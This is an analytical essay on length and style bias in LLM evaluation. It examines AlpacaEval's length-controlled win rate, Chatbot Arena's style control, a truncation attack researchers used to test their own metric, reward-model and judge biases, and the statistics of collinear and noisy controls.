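The first term, $\theta_m$, is the system's strength. The second term applies $\tanh$ to the difference in length between the system's answer, $L_m$, and the baseline's, $L_b$, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The function flattens out towards 1 and −1, so extra text soon stops mattering. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's enters as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ is how strongly the system's results depend on that difficulty. The choice of system doesn't affect an instruction's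 difficulty, but including difficulty makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues fit the equation in two rounds. They first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with a joint regression on all the systems. They then hold those difficulties fixed and estimate $\theta_m$, $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ for one system at a time, so that adding a system to the leaderboard does not change the older scores. A system's length slope, $\phi_m$, therefore comes only from its own answers. It reflects how much better the system did on instructions where its answers were much longer than the baseline's, compared with instructions where they were about as long or shorter.

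The last step is to predict what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. The length term is then zero, which leaves

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot E_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m + \psi_m \gamma_x)\big].$$

Suppose a system has $\theta_m = -0.4$ and $\phi_m = 1$, with the instruction term left out. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76)$, or 59%. With the length term set to zero, it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. The adjustment moves the system from above 50% to below it, even though no one wrote or judged a shorter answer.

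The length-controlled result keeps two properties of a win rate. A baseline compared with itself gets 50%, and if one system beats another 70% of the time, the second beats the first 30% of the time. Dividing a win rate by length would break both.

### What happened to the scores

On the March 2024 leaderboard, adjusting for length mostly helped proprietary systems, which tended to give shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were on average 56% as long as the baseline's, rose from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places, landing just behind that version of GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues think some developers of open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

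They also tested how much a developer could change a score through the prompt alone. They told six systems either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The table gives each win rate in percent, before and after the length adjustment.

| System | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
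| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

Relative to the average score, the spread across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The other systems improved much less. The range for the June 2023 GPT-4 went from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Measuring in points slightly understates the adjustment's effect, since a rise from 7% to 13% changes the odds more than a rise from 16% to 22%. But the choice of prompt could still move most of these scores by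 a fair amount.

A prompt that asks for concise or detailed answers should arguably affect a system's score. A system that tries to be concise may leave out something useful, and if a request for detail makes an answer more complete, a good measure of quality should rise. Dubois and colleagues want scores to stay stable across such prompts, partly because users usually think of a leaderboard as ranking models, not combinations of a model and a prompt. On that view, length is a setting, and a model's rank shouldn't depend on it.

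The same table allows a rough check of the "equal length" prediction. The regression predicts that the June 2023 GPT-4 would win 30.2% of the time if its answers were as long as the baseline's. When prompted to give as much detail as possible, it won 23.2% of the time. If those detailed answers were about as long as the baseline's, the prediction was too high, but the win rates don't show how long they were.

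### The truncation attack

Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own metric. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, about what one would expect from a system that mostly replies with fragments. Without any safeguard, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Intact versions of GPT-4 scored between 30% and 38%.

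After the attacker cuts some answers down to fragments, the fragments are far shorter than the baseline's answers and lose, while the full answers are about as long as the baseline's and win. A steep length slope fits this pattern almost perfectly. The prediction at equal length then depends only on the full answers, which the attacker kept because they were good. The regression therefore treats the fragments as answers that would have won if they had been longer.

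This attack deliberately creates the same kind of mediator–outcome confounding as in the antidepressant trial. The quality of GPT-4's original answer determined whether the attacker shortened it, and also affected the judge's preference. Completeness can cause similar confounding without an attacker. On some instructions, a system's answers are more complete than the baseline's, which makes them both longer and better.

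The safeguard is regularisation, which penalises large values of the length slope $\phi_m$, so the fitting procedure uses a steep slope only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This brought the score of the truncated answers down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure and twice what Alpaca 7B got with complete answers. Dubois and colleagues saw no perceptible effect on ordinary systems. That is plausible, because an ordinary system has hundreds of mixed results that determine its slope fairly well, so a weak penalty changes little. When length separates wins from losses almost perfectly, the data barely limit how steep the slope of a logistic regression can be, and even a weak penalty matters.

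Either a system's strength or the length of its answers could explain some of its wins and losses. The penalty assumes that this shared variation should go to the system first and only the remainder to length. This is clearly right for the truncated answers, since a system that replies with fragments is a bad system. It could also be right for a system whose longest answers are its best because they cover the most, but there the penalty is too weak to make much difference, so most of the shared variation goes to length.

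### Style control in Chatbot Arena

By August 2024 the Chatbot Arena ranking, which comes from visitors' votes between anonymous answers, had some odd features: GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was near the top, and Anthropic's Claude models were lower than many users thought they deserved. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original post on style control from the research group behind the site, looked for an explanation in length and formatting. The site's ranking already came from a Bradley–Terry regression with one strength, $\beta$, per system. Style control adds four features to it:

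$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalised } \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

Here $f_1$ is an answer's length in tokens, and the other three count its headers, bold passages and lists. This regression has a single length coefficient for all the systems, unlike AlpacaEval's.

The length coefficient was 0.249, or 0.267 when length was the only style feature. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation of relative length wins 56% of the time against an equally strong rival. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from their appearing in longer answers.

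With all four controls, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length wasn't always the main reason a model's rank changed, despite its large coefficient. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by only two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it by eight.

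An effect of 0.249 equals about 43 points on the usual Elo scale, which is also large compared with the gaps between today's leading systems. On 22 November 2026, only 26 points separated first and tenth place on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), as the site is now called. The coefficient is over two years old and may well have changed, but an effect close to that size could change the order of the top models.

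LMSYS conceded in its post that the "definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation". It also warned that length may correlate with substantive quality in ways the regression can't account for. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better. LMSYS therefore planned randomised trials of length and formatting. When Arena later extended the method to the emotional tone of answers, it still described the analysis as observational and warned that a positive tone might correlate with better answers.

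Style control remains in use. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as one reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, which is easy to extend with extra features. The historical rankings Arena released in April 2026 include versions with and without style control for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes Scale AI's competing leaderboard, which also controls for style.

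But Arena doesn't apply it everywhere. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard switched to the ordinary ranking by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in chat. In May 2026, the site used the same kind of regression to remove an advantage for the answer on the left. This bias is much easier to correct, because an answer's content doesn't affect which side it appears on.

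### Is the better system at equal length the better system?

Suppose a developer copies the baseline system and makes a single improvement. Half of all prompts need a safety warning, and the copy adds one where the baseline doesn't. The judge prefers the copy's answer on those prompts 80% of the time. On the other half, the two systems give identical answers and the judge picks each one half the time. The copy's raw win rate is therefore 65%.

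Suppose we fit the AlpacaEval regression without the instruction term or the penalty. The systems tie where their responses are equally long, so $\theta_m$ is zero. The copy does better only where it writes more, so the whole improvement goes into the length slope. The length-controlled win rate is therefore exactly 50% and shows none of the developer's improvement.

If the copy had instead added a paragraph of repetition, and the judge had mistakenly liked it just as much, 50% would be the right answer. The regression cannot distinguish the two cases, because the lengths and the judge's preferences are the same in both.

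Real systems differ in more ways than this, and controlling for length usually leaves some of their direct effect in the estimate. The linear example with a stronger and a weaker system is probably closer to the typical case. With length as the only control, the estimate in that example included 0.6 of the stronger system's direct effect of 1.0.

A defender of length control can reply that reading takes time and that users want quality per word. If two answers contain the same information, the shorter one is nearly always better, and a judge who prefers the longer one is making a mistake. A system that covers more isn't necessarily giving people what they asked for, either.

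The length-controlled win rate compares systems at the baseline's length and doesn't measure quality per word. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote longer answers than the other leading proprietary systems on the leaderboard. The choice of length can affect the ranking because each system has its own length slope. Suppose system A has a strength of 0.2 and a slope of 0.2, and system B has a strength of 0 and a slope of 1. At the baseline's length, A is ahead, 0.2 to 0. If both wrote one standard deviation more, B would be ahead, 0.76 to 0.35. The published ranking gives only one order, although a user who wants a short answer and one who wants a thorough report could reasonably prefer different systems.

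If length is just a setting that users can change by asking, the fair comparison is between systems that have all been asked for the same length. The AlpacaEval regression instead relies on differences between instructions, and a system's answers to these vary in length partly because some questions need more explanation than others.

### Agreement with human votes

The main evidence for the adjustment is that it brought AlpacaEval closer to human opinion. Across 38 systems, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, so the improvement is probably real, but not certainly. They also tried two simpler corrections, which reached correlations of 0.95 and 0.96.

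However, the Arena ranking used for this comparison had no style control, and LMSYS later found that Arena voters favour long answers too. Better agreement with their votes therefore can't show that length should have no weight. Suppose voters give length a weight of 0.25 and the judge gives it a weight of 1. Setting the judge's weight to zero reduces the error from 0.75 to 0.25, so the correlation rises even though the adjustment goes too far. A partial correction would match the votes better still.

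The rise in agreement is good evidence only that the judge rewarded length more than voters did, or that developers had tuned their systems to the judge's preferences. Either would be a good reason to correct the judge. Comparing against the style-controlled Arena ranking instead wouldn't settle the larger question of whether length is a confounder or a mediator, because both rankings would then remove the advantage of systems that win by covering more.

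Human votes are also an imperfect measure of quality for other reasons. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* found a similar problem with AI judges, whose preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

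In July 2026, Arena began checking answers for factual errors directly. It wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job, and that the deeper worry is that style hides errors. Software extracts checkable claims from a sample of answers, search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison. An optional version of the leaderboard gives these results a weight of 25% and human votes 75%.

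Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a system's factuality and its popularity with voters. It notes that a long answer full of facts may seem comprehensive and win the vote while also introducing mistakes. But the new score doesn't reward coverage. An answer with two true claims scores as well as one with ten, so only voters can reward the extra claims.

### Systems that never write at the compared length

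All these adjustments need data on how each system performs at the length where they compare it, a requirement called positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. If a system's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there is no evidence of how good they would be at the baseline's length.

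They suspected this problem in their own results. They had trained several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one trained to imitate answers by the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. This version's answers became 1,883 characters longer on average. It scored 43.9% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, slightly above the original model's 41.5% and well below their best version's 49.1%. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval seemed far too high given those scores.

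The form of the regression may explain why the error went in that direction. If a system's answers are usually one to three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the length variable lies between 0.76 and 0.995 after the $\tanh$, so it is almost constant. A strong system and a weak one that benefits from its length would then produce nearly the same data. The penalty on the length slope favours the first explanation, so the system keeps most of its raw win rate. This safeguard against very short answers would then protect very long ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest the positivity problem as a possibility but didn't test it.

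The length-balanced win rate, one of the simpler corrections that Dubois and colleagues tried, makes missing data easier to notice. It averages a system's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's and its win rate on shorter ones. If a system rarely writes the shorter answer, half of its score depends on a few cases. This also makes the metric easy to game. The truncation attack raised the score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the regularised regression. The regression handles sparse data better, but it does so by extending a fitted curve to lengths where there may be few or no answers.

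Chatbot Arena's style control instead uses one length coefficient for all systems, so it can adjust the score of a system that always writes long responses by using the effect of length estimated from the others. This works only if length has the same effect on every system's score. Otherwise, the adjustment will lower the score too much for a system whose extra words are mostly explanation and too little for one that pads.

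A few answers of the right length aren't enough either if they all come from one kind of prompt. A wordy system may match the baseline's length only on simple factual questions, where both write a sentence or two. The prediction for essays and travel plans at equal length would then depend on how well the system answers simple factual questions.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest, as a next step, prompting systems for shorter or longer answers when the data lack them. This would at least replace extrapolation with answers the systems wrote.

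## How much of length is information and how much is padding

A length control can remove bias or quality, depending on what the extra words contain. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. Some repeated themselves, some went off topic and some covered the topic in more detail. The judge treated these kinds of extra text very differently.

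### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues write $Q_e(z \mid x)$ for the quality of response $z$ to instruction $x$ according to evaluator $e$, and assume that it has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D_e$, is the probability that the evaluator accepts the response. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity, not length. Information mass, $H_e$, is the amount of information in the response, which tends to grow with length. The equation has no separate term for length, so if it is right, extra words raise the score only by adding information, and information mass is a mediator between length and score.

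The measure of information mass is conditional entropy, which in its standard form is

$$H(Z \mid X) = -\sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log p(z \mid x),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of text $z$ after prompt $x$, and $p(x,z)$ is the probability of the two together. Entropy is low when the prompt makes the text easy to guess and high when many different texts are about equally likely. A second copy of a paragraph is very easy to guess, so it adds almost nothing. Hu and colleagues use a version by the mathematician John von Neumann, which works on a matrix representing the text instead of on a list of probabilities. It also rises when the text becomes more varied.

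### Repetition, digression and detail

In the main experiments, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a change that made no difference would leave the win rate at 50%.

To test repetition, Hu and colleagues included each answer three times. Their measure of information mass stayed the same, but the win rate fell below 50%, which they attributed to a loss of consistency. Results were similar with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B gave the tripled answers a far higher win rate. Zheng and colleagues found a similar split between judges on rephrased lists. A length coefficient may therefore reflect a preference for padding in a weak judge and something else in a strong one.

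GPT-4 wrote the digressive answers under a prompt to leave the core topic and add trivia, unrelated details and anecdotes. Entropy stayed close to that of the ordinary answers, and the win rate was again well below 50%. This doesn't quite isolate the effect of adding irrelevant text, because GPT-4 wrote a new answer each time and may have dropped useful content to make room for the anecdotes. Appending the anecdotes to the original answer would have been a cleaner test.

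Asking for more detail had the opposite effect. The next table compares three prompts: one asks for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, called "Quality Enhancement", for answers that are detailed, relevant and logical. The figures are win rates in percent against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The human raters were 25 professionals and researchers from the tech industry.

| Prompt | AI judge | Human raters | AI judge, length-controlled |
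|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 15.96 | 10.81 | 35.16 |
| Detailed | 65.83 | 61.61 | 54.13 |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.16 | 66.70 | 49.37 |

The Quality Enhancement prompt raised GPT-4's win rate from 50.00% to 70.16%, GPT-3.5's from 15.47% to 29.89%, Llama 3 70B's from 34.32% to 56.50% and Qwen1.5 72B's from 28.27% to 48.87%. Most of GPT-4's gain probably came from the request for detail, since the plain detailed prompt had produced 15.83 of the 20.16 points. Ten reward models in common use at the time matched the judge's preference for detail, and all of them scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest and its concise ones lowest.

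In the table, the judge preferred detailed answers to concise ones no more strongly than the human raters did, and its preference was weaker than theirs for Qwen's answers. The gap between detailed and concise answers was 49.9 points for the judge and 50.8 for the human raters. With answers by Llama 3 70B the gaps were 39.7 and 40.5, and with Qwen's they were 29.5 and 36.3. If the judge had an excessive preference for length, its gaps should have been wider than the human raters' gaps.

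The length-controlled win rate puts the Quality Enhancement prompt at 49.37%, slightly below GPT-4's ordinary answers and below the plain detailed prompt, but people ranked it above both. This mismatch is weak evidence for the flaw in length control that Hu and colleagues infer from it, because the length-controlled figure estimates the result at equal length, and people were choosing between answers of unequal length. Still, a developer who read the 49.37% as proof that the prompt adds only padding would discard an improvement that human readers noticed.

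People may reward length for its own sake too. Length had the largest coefficient in Chen and colleagues' analysis of human ratings, so agreement between people and the judge doesn't guarantee that the extra detail was useful. When Hu and colleagues compared the answers with reference answers in the same 200-word length band, human raters preferred the Quality Enhancement answers 56.02% of the time, down from 66.70%. That drop doesn't measure padding, because the longer reference answers presumably contained more information as well.

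### How far more words help

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers within set word ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words and had an average entropy of 0.569.

| Words requested | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.73% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.34% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.58% |
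| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.20% |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 0.635 | 66.98% |

Between the first two rows, every 100 extra words add about 13 points. By the fourth row, the gain has fallen to about 5 points per 100 words, and in the last row it is negative. So the share of useful content in extra text seems to shrink as answers grow, at least by this judge's scores. A plausible reason is that GPT-4 had to fill the requested range whether or not the question needed so many words.

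One AlpacaEval instruction asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 as judge ranked an answer of around 600 words above a much shorter one, but human raters preferred the shorter one. A length control would correct the judge's error here, but if the prompt asked for a comparison of pension schemes, the same control might penalise an answer for comparing all of them.

### What entropy leaves out

Entropy keeps rising in the last row of the table while the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of desirability, such as poorer consistency, in very long answers. They may be right, but they did not measure desirability separately, so their equation can fit almost any observed win rate.

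More fundamentally, entropy measures how unpredictable or varied a text is, which is a poor guide to how useful it is to a reader. In an answer about ibuprofen, a wrong dose is harder to predict than the correct one. A warning about stomach ulcers may be predictable because many medical texts contain it, while 50 words about a neighbour's sailing trip would be much less predictable. The digression experiment showed the same problem with real answers, which the judge disliked even though their entropy was about normal.

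Relevance therefore has to count as desirability, which is where Hu and colleagues put it. Completeness then matches neither component, because it depends on both the amount of content and its relevance. Adding the ibuprofen warning would increase information mass by adding new text, and it might increase desirability by making the answer more acceptable to a careful reader. A researcher who added entropy to a regression to control for completeness would capture only part of it, along with much irrelevant variety.

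The experiment with detailed answers has a related weakness. Hu and colleagues meant it to change only information mass, but they prompted GPT-4 to "cover all relevant aspects thoroughly", which is close to a definition of completeness. The higher win rate is therefore good evidence that the judge rewards complete answers, but weaker evidence that it rewards information in the sense of entropy.

Adding the two components in the equation also assumes that a given amount of extra information is worth as much in a false or abusive answer as in a correct and polite one. This seems unlikely, because three more paragraphs of insults would probably make an abusive answer worse, and more detailed instructions for taking the wrong dose would make a medical answer more dangerous. Hu and colleagues' main experiments changed one component at a time, which can show that both matter but not how they combine.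 To test the assumption, they would have had to vary both together, for example by comparing short and long versions of answers with the same error.

Finally, the judge that is supposed to detect quality also defines it. $Q_e$ is high when evaluator $e$ prefers the response, so the finding that information raises quality means that GPT-4 prefers answers with more information. This helps explain GPT-4's scores, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 is right to prefer those answers, and none of the win rates shows whether the added details were true.

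### Longer solutions to the same maths problem

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems, where correctness doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, with similar lengths on average, and had the same model expand the correct one to at least two or three times its length without changing the answer. They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If wordiness made no difference, that rate would be the same whether the correct solution was concise or wordy.

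The fourth column of the next table is the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with many kinds of task. The last column is the average correlation among 64 ordinary solutions to the same maths problem.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Wordy correct solution wins | Correlation, mixed tasks | Correlation, same maths problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
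| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.022 |

On solutions of similar length, the older DeBERTa model does no better than chance, so it evidently can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones here. It scores 83.7% when the correct solution is longer, but it would presumably favor a longer incorrect solution about as often. The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution gets longer, and the AllenAI model ends up not far above chance.

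Some of that loss could be deserved, because a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the expansions, and a clumsy or confusing expansion may merit a lower score than the original. But the test counts cases where an expansion scores lower than a wrong answer, and even a clumsy expansion can hardly merit that.

Fein and colleagues, who remove a length-related direction from the reward models' internal activations, say their target is "not global length neutrality", so scores may still correlate with length overall. They want a reward model to neither reward nor penalize length among equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone can't put a wrong answer first. Treating equally correct answers the same regardless of length is a stricter requirement than keeping wordy wrong answers from winning. A reward model that gave a small bonus for explaining each step and a far larger one for being right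 would break the stricter requirement, but it would never prefer a wrong answer because of its length. Such a reward model might be better for a pupil trying to learn the method.

The correlations in the table support the decision not to aim for neutrality. All five models give higher scores to longer responses across mixed tasks. A developer who saw only the AllenAI model's correlation of 0.369 would conclude that it rewards length and might add a length penalty, although the model already gives wordy maths solutions much lower scores. Its scores barely vary with length among ordinary solutions to the same problem.

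These results are compatible because length varies for different reasons in each case, so no single number can describe the AllenAI model's length bias. In the expanded solutions, the extra words are unnecessary explanation. In the mixed tasks, a longer response may well cover more, and the correlation also compares scores across prompts, which aren't on a common scale. Ordinary solutions to one problem differ in length for many reasons, including extra steps, false starts and restatements of the question.

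Equal correctness is a sensible standard for school maths, where a correct solution has little left to add, but it is too coarse for open questions. Both ibuprofen answers are correct, so under this standard they should receive the same score, with no credit for the warning about ulcers and blood thinners. For such a question, the answers would also have to be equally complete before any remaining effect of length counted as a bias. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended tasks where nobody can verify the answer.

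### Detail that contradicts the image

An invented drug interaction would take as many words to describe as a real one and might look just as informative. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, often reward such invented detail when they judge between two answers to a question about an image.

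In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly explains that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined from the image.

Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. An answer is informative, in their sense, if it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image and with instructions to ignore correctness. They then calculated how often a judge agreed with human annotators in two groups of pairs:

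$$\text{informativeness bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{people preferred the more informative answer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{people preferred the less informative answer}}$$

As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer and in 26.3% of the other pairs, a bias of 59.0 points. Its overall accuracy was 66.5%. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always picked that answer without looking at the images would have been slightly more accurate. Removing the images from GPT-4o's input lowered its accuracy by only one point.

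The 59 points probably overstate the harm somewhat. Zou and colleagues assume that when people preferred the less informative answer, they did so because it was more accurate, but some may have just liked a short reply. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as informative, so agreement with itself may inflate its own figure. That can't explain the bias in other judges, which was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B.

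Zou and colleagues then kept only pairs whose answers were about equally long. The bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini and from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama. At least three quarters of the bias remained for each judge, so these judges favour apparent substance even between answers of similar length.

If researchers regressed GPT-4o's choices on length and the amount of detail, detail would probably keep a large positive coefficient. Part of that coefficient would come from pairs like the one about the park, where the detail is false, so it wouldn't show that the judge rewards substance or that the length control has removed the bias. Some of the effect attributed to length would also come from the judge's preference for informative answers, which is only sometimes justified. Researchers would need to measure accuracy as well as detail before interpreting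 detail's coefficient as a reward for quality.

Zou and colleagues describe informativeness bias as the root cause of length bias, but their own attempts to reduce the two biases only partly support this. When GPT-4o first answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference, its length bias fell by 16.0 points and its informativeness bias by 10.1. With a method called BIRCH, in which the judge corrects both candidate answers against the image and merges them into a reference, length bias fell by 12.6 points and informativeness bias by 14.2. If informativeness bias simply caused length bias, BIRCH should have reduced length bias more than the first method did.

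BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy in judging answers to 75.8%. But in the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o still agreed with them only 45.3% of the time.

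## Collinearity and poorly measured quality

Longer answers tend to be more complete, so it may be hard to separate the effects of length and completeness in a regression. This collinearity makes the coefficients less precise, which collecting more responses solves. Researchers also rarely have an accurate measure of completeness, which is a more serious problem. Length then partly stands in for the completeness that the measure misses, and the length coefficient is biased no matter how many responses they collect.

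### What collinearity costs

Suppose a researcher measures completeness perfectly and regresses scores on completeness and length. The standard error of each coefficient shows how much the estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the study with new responses. If $r$ is the correlation between completeness and length, collinearity multiplies the variance of each estimate by the variance inflation factor:

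$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

When length and completeness correlate at $r = 0.5$, the variance inflation factor is 1.33. Standard errors grow with its square root, so they are 15% larger than they would be without correlation. At $r = 0.9$ the factor is 5.3 and standard errors are 2.3 times as large. They grow because the regression estimates the effect of length from answers that differ in length but not in completeness, and at $r = 0.9$ only 19% of the variance in length remains for that comparison. The estimates are still right on average, and the researcher can recover the lost precision with 5.3 times as many responses.

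The errors in the two coefficients also tend to cancel when the coefficients are added. If completeness and length have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their estimated coefficients has 19 times the variance of their sum. The regression can therefore predict quite well how the score changes when an answer becomes both longer and more complete, even if it poorly divides that change between the two variables.

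With more than two explanatory variables, $r^2$ becomes the $R^2$ from a regression of length on all the others. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, calculated variance inflation factors for people's answers in research interviews. They had GPT-5.4 rate how much each of 16,940 answers contributed to the study's published findings, and regressed the ratings on ten characteristics of the answers. Length had the highest factor, 2.25, followed by specificity at 2.21. So collinearity made the standard error for length 1.5 times as large, which matters little in a sample of that size.

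Surprisal measures how unpredictable a word is. Ivey and colleagues used average surprisal per word as their measure of informativeness because total surprisal grows with almost every word and so overlaps more with length. When they replaced average surprisal and length with total surprisal, its standardised coefficient was 0.041, close to the 0.048 for length, and $R^2$ did not change, so total surprisal was just a proxy for length. Anyone who controls for an information measure, including Hu and colleagues' information mass, should check for the same problem.

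Dropping length to reduce collinearity changes what the completeness coefficient estimates. Dropping it is fine if the researcher wants the total effect of completeness, but then the causal question justifies the choice, not the size of the standard errors.

### When the measure of completeness is noisy

In the next example the reward model has no length bias at all. The score $R$ equals completeness, $C$. Length $L$ is the sum of completeness and padding, $P$. The researcher can't observe completeness directly and has only a noisy measure of it, $C^*$:

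$$R = C, \qquad L = C + P, \qquad C^* = C + u$$

Completeness, padding and the noise $u$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Measured completeness and length therefore each have a variance of 2, and their covariance with each other and with the score is 1. If $a$ is the coefficient on measured completeness and $b$ the coefficient on length, least squares requires

$$2a + b = 1, \qquad a + 2b = 1,$$

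so both coefficients are 1/3. Length seems to raise the score as much as completeness does, although this reward model ignores length.

The regression predicts the score as accurately as possible, which here means estimating true completeness as accurately as possible. Measured completeness and length each equal true completeness plus noise of the same size, so length serves as a second measurement of completeness and gets the same weight as the first.

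Collinearity isn't the cause, since the correlation between measured completeness and length is only 0.5 and the variance inflation factor is 1.33. More data makes the mistake more convincing, because the standard error of the length coefficient falls from about 0.047 with 100 responses to 0.0047 with 10,000, while the coefficient stays near 0.333. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same pattern in simulations of psychological studies. Tests of whether one trait predicted an outcome beyond a related trait gave false positives most often with large samples and moderately reliable measures, in some cases almost every time.

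A noisy control is usually better than none. With length alone in the regression, its coefficient would be 0.50, so adding measured completeness removes a third of the error. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) calls this partial improvement the conventional wisdom, which several mathematical results support under certain assumptions. In a simulation in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), noise in a control variable left a bias that didn't shrink as the sample grew. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) uses causal diagrams to explain such bias. Holding a noisy measurement fixed doesn't hold the true variable fixed, so the back-door path stays open.

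The completeness coefficient is also biased. Its true value is 1, but a regression on measured completeness alone gives 0.50, because half the variance of the measure is noise. Adding length lowers it to 0.33. Length has no effect on the score, so adding it would not have biased the estimate if completeness were measured perfectly. Because the measure is noisy, the length control removes real quality from the estimate. Calling length a mediator instead of a confounder doesn't solve the problem, because researchers run the same statistical test in both cases, as *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out.

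If the noise has variance $s$ and padding has variance $p$, the coefficients are

$$a = \frac{p}{s + p + sp}, \qquad b = \frac{s}{s + p + sp}.$$

| Variance of noise | Variance of padding | Coefficient on completeness | Coefficient on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
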